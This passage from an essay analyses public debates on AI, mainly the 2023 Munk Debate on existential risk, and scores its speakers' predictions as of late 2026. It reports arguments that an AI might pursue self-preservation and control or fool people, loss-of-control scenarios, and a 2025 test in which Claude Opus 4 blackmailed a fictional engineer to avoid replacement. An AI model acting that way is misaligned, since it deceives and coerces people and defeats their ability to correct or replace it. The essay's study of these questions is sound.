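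Connock and Stephen also influenced how readers understood the text. In the sentence "We are not smart enough to make AI ethical", they inserted "the AIs" after "We". Wakefield took "we" to mean humans. Her reading is more natural, because humans wrote the text the model learned from.

Debaters often argue both sides, so doing so doesn't prove that a speaker has no views. But Lawrence could step outside the debate and say what he really thought, while asking Megatron for its real opinion would only have given it another prompt to continue.

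Connock explained the technology better about six months later, when the school held another Union debate, on whether AI would soon create most of the world's content. This time an AI system imitated famous writers, and its Shakespeare produced verses for both sides. In Saïd Business School's *AI brings together William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Oscar Wilde and Winston Churchill*, Connock says the system is "merely statistically exploring training datasets" and gives a different answer each time it receives the same prompt.

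This weakens one of the directors' more striking stories from 2021. They had also asked Megatron to oppose the motion that data will become the century's most fought-over resource, and reported that it "simply couldn't, or wouldn't" do so. Instead it produced a warning about surveillance. A second attempt might have produced a good speech against the motion. The organisers could have looked for a stable opinion by asking the same question many times in neutral wordings and counting the answers.

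### Which Megatron was it?

The organisers credited Megatron to the chipmaker Nvidia, but they probably used a model that Facebook had trained. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, described Nvidia's method for splitting a large model across many chips, and other groups then used the method and the name. Thompson (2021), who catalogues language models, distinguishes three:

| Model | Who trained it | Parameters | Training text |
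|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | Wikipedia, news, stories and web pages (174 GB) |
| Megatron-11b, 2020 | Facebook AI Research | 11 billion | The same text as RoBERTa, an earlier Facebook model (about 160 GB) |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 2021 | Nvidia and Microsoft | 530 billion | A collection called the Pile, plus other sources |

The school's report calls its model "Megatron 11B", and *Megatron-11b*, a documentation page for the software library fairseq, confirms that the model of that name was trained on RoBERTa's data. The organisers' description of the data also fits, since they listed Wikipedia, 63 million English news articles from 2016 to 2019 and 38 gigabytes of "Reddit discourse". *RoBERTa* (2019) lists Wikipedia, the same number of English news articles, dated September 2016 to February 2019, and the same amount of web text.

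That web text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, and didn't include the Reddit conversations about them. Wakefield nonetheless described it as posts and comments, and Connock and Stephen joked that it must have been a depressing read.

Other reports identify the model differently. *Reddit-trained artificial intelligence warns researchers about… itself*, a news story reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, names Megatron-Turing NLG. Another story on the foundation's site says the model learned from the Pile, but gives the same figures for news articles and Reddit as the organisers. Wakefield's "Megatron LLB" looks like a misreading of "11B". Of the three models, only Facebook's fits both the name and the figures, but identifying it as the one used is still an inference.

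### Later debates

ChatGPT debated whether AI will destroy the human race in the Cambridge Union's chamber during the first Cambridge Tech Week. Julian Huppert, who read out ChatGPT's speeches, describes the debate in *Could AI destroy humanity?* (Jesus College, Cambridge). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought that a future AI as capable as humans might wipe people out. Victoria Baines of Gresham College argued that people's lives are already so digital that they would struggle to live without technology. Brian Mullins, of the company Mind Foundry, expected AI to make life easier and reduce the chance that people harm themselves. Huppert's side won by 81 votes to 39.

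Huppert published one of his instructions to ChatGPT, which shows that he supplied the speech's opinions. He told it to explain "why you do not believe that AI will destroy humanity", to add a joke or two and to implore people to vote no. ChatGPT's reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh included the line that its primary goal was to ensure humanity's survival. A speechwriter with that brief would have written something similar, so the line is no evidence about the system's goals. Huppert was less reassured than his audience. He wrote that ChatGPT's persuasiveness scared him and that he worried for the future.

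On 12 October 2023 the Cambridge Union debated the motion that AI is an existential threat. Connor Leahy (2023) opened for the motion in *This House Believes Artificial Intelligence Is An Existential Threat*, followed by Rebecca Gorman (2023). Both run companies that work on keeping AI in line with human intentions, so they were probably arguing what they believed. No vote tally appears to be public.

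The Oxford Union published a clearer result on 25 October 2025, when it rejected the motion "This House Believes That ChatGPT is Better Than Your Tutor" by 52 votes to 17. In *ChatGPT vs Your Tutor*, Chang, one of three new students who spoke for the motion, describes how they tried to defend it. Natalie Curtis presented ChatGPT as a supplement to teaching, which is easier to defend than the motion but doesn't prove it. Chang argued that Oxford's exams reward looking clever more than understanding, and that machines are good at looking clever. Mia Tipp took "better" to mean "more desirable", and said that a shy student might prefer a chatbot that doesn't judge them.

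On the other side, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg said ChatGPT doesn't understand its own words. Matthew Williams, who teaches politics at Oxford, said tutorials teach students "how to survive being wrong". Kaelyn Grace Apple, an educator with a large online following, argued that AI needs new human ideas to learn from, and that students who rely on it will produce fewer of them. Chang writes that the students expected to lose. They had the harder side and much less experience than their opponents, and the vote can't show how much each mattered.

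## The 2023 Munk Debate on AI as an existential threat

On 22 June 2023, less than seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" sold out Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, and Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Mila AI institute in Montreal, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Bengio and LeCun, who were on opposite sides, had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

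Mitchell had already argued this side on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021. CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) records that her opponent, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, considered the attempt to build true AI one of the greatest existential risks people face.

Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator in Toronto, interviewed all four speakers before the debate and published the interviews in The Hub (Griffiths, 2023). In them, he says the organisers deliberately set a high bar, defining an existential threat as the end of civilisation or a setback from which it never recovers. On stage he gave a similar definition by Nick Bostrom, but only after the opening speeches and rebuttals, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording. The audience therefore cast its first vote without a definition, and the speakers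 didn't all mean the same thing. Mitchell talked about something that would kill essentially everyone, while Bengio also counted a future in which people survive at the mercy of machines.

### Machines smarter than people

Bengio argued that the brain is a biological machine, so he saw no scientific reason why people couldn't build an equally capable artificial one. A digital machine would also have advantages, he said, because computers can share what they learn and read the whole internet quickly. He thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had something like human intuition but lacked deliberate reasoning, and that researchers might close that gap in a few years or need decades. He told Griffiths that he had become worried because the latest progress hadn't required new science, only more computing power and data.

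LeCun agreed that people would eventually build such machines, but not that one would emerge by surprise. He thought language models like ChatGPT lacked essential components, which engineers would have to add deliberately, and that engineers could test each version in a closed environment and switch it off. He bet that within five years these models would disappear, replaced by systems that could reason, plan and take direction better.

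Mitchell disagreed with her partner as well as her opponents. She doubted that a model trained on text could know what people know about the world, because people learn by having bodies and acting on things from infancy, and much of what they learn never gets written down. On stage she also said that researchers in the 1950s and 60s had made similar predictions about superintelligent machines and had been wrong. Tegmark replied that researchers had recently made the opposite mistake, expecting machines to take decades to master language.

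These mistakes are a good reason to be unsure about dates, which weakens Mitchell's case more than Bengio's. Bengio allowed for anything from a few years to a few decades, while Mitchell was confident that nothing of the kind would happen in the foreseeable future. Her point about text also applies to only one approach to AI, while the motion was about AI research in general, including LeCun's.

### Losing control, or giving it away

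Tegmark described three ways AI could lead to disaster. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human goals and wipe people out as a side effect, as people have wiped out species by clearing rainforest. Someone might order a perfectly obedient AI to kill as many people as possible. Or competition might lead people to give up control, because companies with AI chief executives, armies with AI generals and countries with AI governments would outcompete the rest.

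Bengio explained why a machine might resist people without ill will towards them. Continuing to exist helps with almost any goal, so self-preservation is a useful subgoal. To preserve itself, the machine may need to control its environment, which includes people, and it may do so by pleasing or fooling them. The original goal will probably also be slightly wrong, because it is very hard to specify exactly what you want.

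LeCun replied that intelligence doesn't produce a desire to dominate. He said humans have that desire because they evolved as a hierarchical social species, like baboons and chimpanzees, whereas orangutans don't want to dominate. Engineers could therefore build intelligent machines without that desire. But Bengio's machine would seek control even without a desire to dominate, because control helps with whatever else it is trying to do.

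LeCun's proposed design is a better answer. He called it objective-driven AI. People would set the system's objectives and build in safety constraints, including something like empathy. Engineers would start with a system about as smart as a mouse, check that it behaved, and only then make a smarter one. He compared this to the decades of work that made turbojets reliable. Tegmark thought this kind of gradual refinement worked for weaker technologies but not for one as powerful as superhuman AI. *Munk Debate on AI*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Bengio pointing out that by proposing a solution, LeCun had accepted "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed".

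LeCun had conceded even more in his interview with Griffiths. He said nobody had built his design, "so we don't know if it works". He also said that if scaling up the existing kind of chatbot did lead to human-level intelligence, the result would be "intrinsically unsafe", but he didn't believe scaling would get there. Much of his confidence about safety therefore depended on his forecast about which technology would succeed.

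Mitchell criticised the idea that a machine could be smarter than people at everything yet fail to realise that someone who asks it to fix climate change doesn't want humanity to go extinct. This is a fair objection to scenarios in which a machine misunderstands a request, but it doesn't show that a machine which understands what people want will care about it. A commenter on von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), another LessWrong post, thought the proposition had missed a chance to make this point. Tegmark did argue that intelligence is only a tool, and that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse.

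Mitchell also warned against exaggerated evidence. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test that keeps bots off websites) and lied to the worker. She investigated and found that GPT-4 couldn't access the web, and that a person had suggested using a worker and had typed everything in.

She considered misuse the only plausible route to catastrophe, but didn't think AI added much to it. She argued that terrorists can already learn to make weapons online, and that any attack would have to get past many layers of institutions and technology. LeCun added that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they would have more powerful AI, and that social networks already rely on AI to remove terrorist propaganda. That comparison is not very reassuring, because an engineered disease might need to succeed only once, while some propaganda can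 get through without disaster.

On competition, the opposition doubted that AI would always make companies perform better, and noted that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their agency. The proposition answered that workers moved from physical to mental work when machines became stronger than people, but would have no other kind of work to move to if machines became better at both. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism for extinction. Their complaint is fairest about the last step of the competition scenario, because Tegmark explained how people might end up powerless and economically useless but then told Griffiths only that it was "pretty obvious that that could end badly".

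### How much risk makes a threat?

"We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," Tegmark said. In his closing speech, he told the audience that even a small chance was reason enough to vote for the motion. That standard makes the motion almost impossible to reject, because nobody can prove that such an uncertain risk is exactly zero. It also makes a vote for the motion less informative.

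LeCun called the risk negligible and compared it to the risk from an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, according to von Wendt. Mitchell wouldn't give a number but thought the risk was very low. Von Wendt, who writes about AI safety and largely agrees with the proposition, puts it above 1%. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-100-million chance of extinction amounts to 80 expected deaths, and a 1% chance to 80 million. Nobody on stage had a way to measure which of these numbers is closer to the actual risk.

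The numbers that circulated were easy to misread. Von Wendt's post originally listed a 10% to 50% estimate from Bengio as the probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio explained in the comments that it was the probability of superhuman AI, and that it came from a show of hands at a workshop of researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), most of whom knew little about AI safety.

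Mitchell wanted scientific evidence before anyone called AI an existential threat. She compared the speculation about extinction to unfounded fears about vaccines, and thought it distracted from disinformation and bias. She also warned that restrictions on AI could deprive people of benefits in health care, science and education. Bengio replied that there is no evidence for a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, but plenty that AI is getting more intelligent. That trend is evidence that more powerful AI is coming, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control it.

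### The vote

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting application failed at the end. According to Video Highlight, Griffiths then asked for a show of hands, called the debate a draw for the time being, and promised to email every ticket buyer a ballot within 24 hours.

A commenter on von Wendt's post reported at the time that the emailed ballots were 64% for the motion and 36% against. The Munk Debates' page for the event lists a three-point swing and the opposition as the winner, although nearly two-thirds of the voters still supported the motion. The commenter saw a four-point gain on the same page, probably because of rounding. Because the percentages are rounded to whole numbers, the real swing could be anywhere between two and four points.

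Two equally persuasive teams would have produced the same result. Suppose an audience of 1,000 starts at 670 to 330 and 9% of each side switches. About 60 supporters and 30 opponents change sides, so support falls to 640, or 64%. The swing rule therefore gives the less popular side an advantage.

Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure is the net change. In the example above, 9% switched. The published totals are consistent with anywhere from 3% to 69% of the audience switching. The share would be 69% if all 33% who opposed the motion had changed sides and 36% had gone the other way. The totals also don't show that the 92% who claimed to be open-minded were wrong about themselves.

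The emailed ballot makes even the direction of the swing doubtful. The organisers' page doesn't give the number of ballots returned. If 60% of opponents and 52.5% of supporters had replied, support would have fallen from 67% to 64% without anyone changing their mind. With 500 replies from a random part of the audience, the standard error would be about two points, so a three-point change from chance alone would also be unremarkable.

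### What were they disagreeing about?

Von Wendt had expected an easy win for Bengio and Tegmark, and admitted he was heavily biased. He suggested that Mitchell's dismissiveness had made LeCun look moderate by comparison, and that the opposition had used arguments familiar to everyone, such as that people have always feared technology. The proposition's arguments were harder for newcomers to follow. Some of his commenters doubted there had been a defeat, given the small swing and the broken vote.

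One commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, and that Tegmark's were so poor that inviting him was a mistake. The commenter still moved towards Bengio's position, because LeCun and Mitchell had said only things the commenter already knew and agreed with.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who favoured the motion, thought the two sides often talked past each other, and listed five ways they did so. The first concerns whether to count the work people will do to prevent a disaster. Fires rarely spread through modern cities, so an outsider can say they are not a big threat, but the fire chief has to treat them as one to keep them from spreading. LeCun spoke like the outsider, and Bengio and Tegmark like the fire chief, so they could have agreed on every fact about AI and still voted differently.

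Byrnes also objected that the speakers kept arguing about when dangerous AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it, though the motion mentioned neither. People would still call a huge meteor an existential threat if it were due to hit Earth in a century. He thought both sides relied on creating a general mood for or against AI. He also thought they confused whether the danger exists with what governments should do about it, since a person can think the danger is real and still oppose a pause in research.

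His last complaint was about Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Here Mitchell assumes that the motion is false instead of showing that it is. If AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, it would deserve attention even if other problems got somewhat less. Her claim about priorities is still reasonable for somebody who already thinks the risk is tiny.

*Munk Debate on AI* likewise concludes that the debate wasn't really about the motion, and suggests debating whether to slow down AI research or whether to release the most advanced models openly. As in New York, the motion's wording let voters answer different questions. But LeCun and Mitchell would have struggled to argue together on the suggested motions too, because LeCun thought human-level AI was coming and could be safe, while Mitchell thought it was too distant to take seriously.

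### The predictions by late 2026

LeCun's bet runs until June 2028. As of December 2026 it looks poor, because the leading AI systems are still language models that generate their output piece by piece. They have also acquired abilities he said they lacked. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained to work through problems in steps before answering, and later models can plan and carry out long tasks. If he is wrong and language models reach human-level intelligence, his own argument implies that they will be unsafe.

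That progress supports Bengio's suspicion that researchers might soon supply the missing reasoning. His overall forecast of a few years to a few decades was too broad to be proven wrong by now. Tegmark told Griffiths that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, or even one. They were wrong by Tegmark's definition, which is AI that is better than people at all jobs, but he didn't say he shared their estimate.

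Mitchell was right that AI wouldn't soon replace every part of human work. She described a person typing everything into GPT-4, but the most advanced systems can now use the web and complete long programming tasks largely on their own.

Some evidence also supports Bengio's claim about self-preservation. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the test shows that such behaviour is possible but does not measure how often it would happen in ordinary use.

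The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that the risk is low. A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years would amount to only about 1% in the three and a half years since the debate. No one has yet tested LeCun's plan on a machine smarter than people, or found out whether defenders with powerful AI can stop every attacker who has it.

The four speakers have mostly kept to their positions. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In October 2025 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that people can build it safely. Mitchell still questioned in 2025 whether the new "reasoning" models reason in a general, humanlike way. LeCun left Meta at the end of that year to start a company that builds AI to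 model the physical world, because he still doesn't think language models will reach human-level intelligence.
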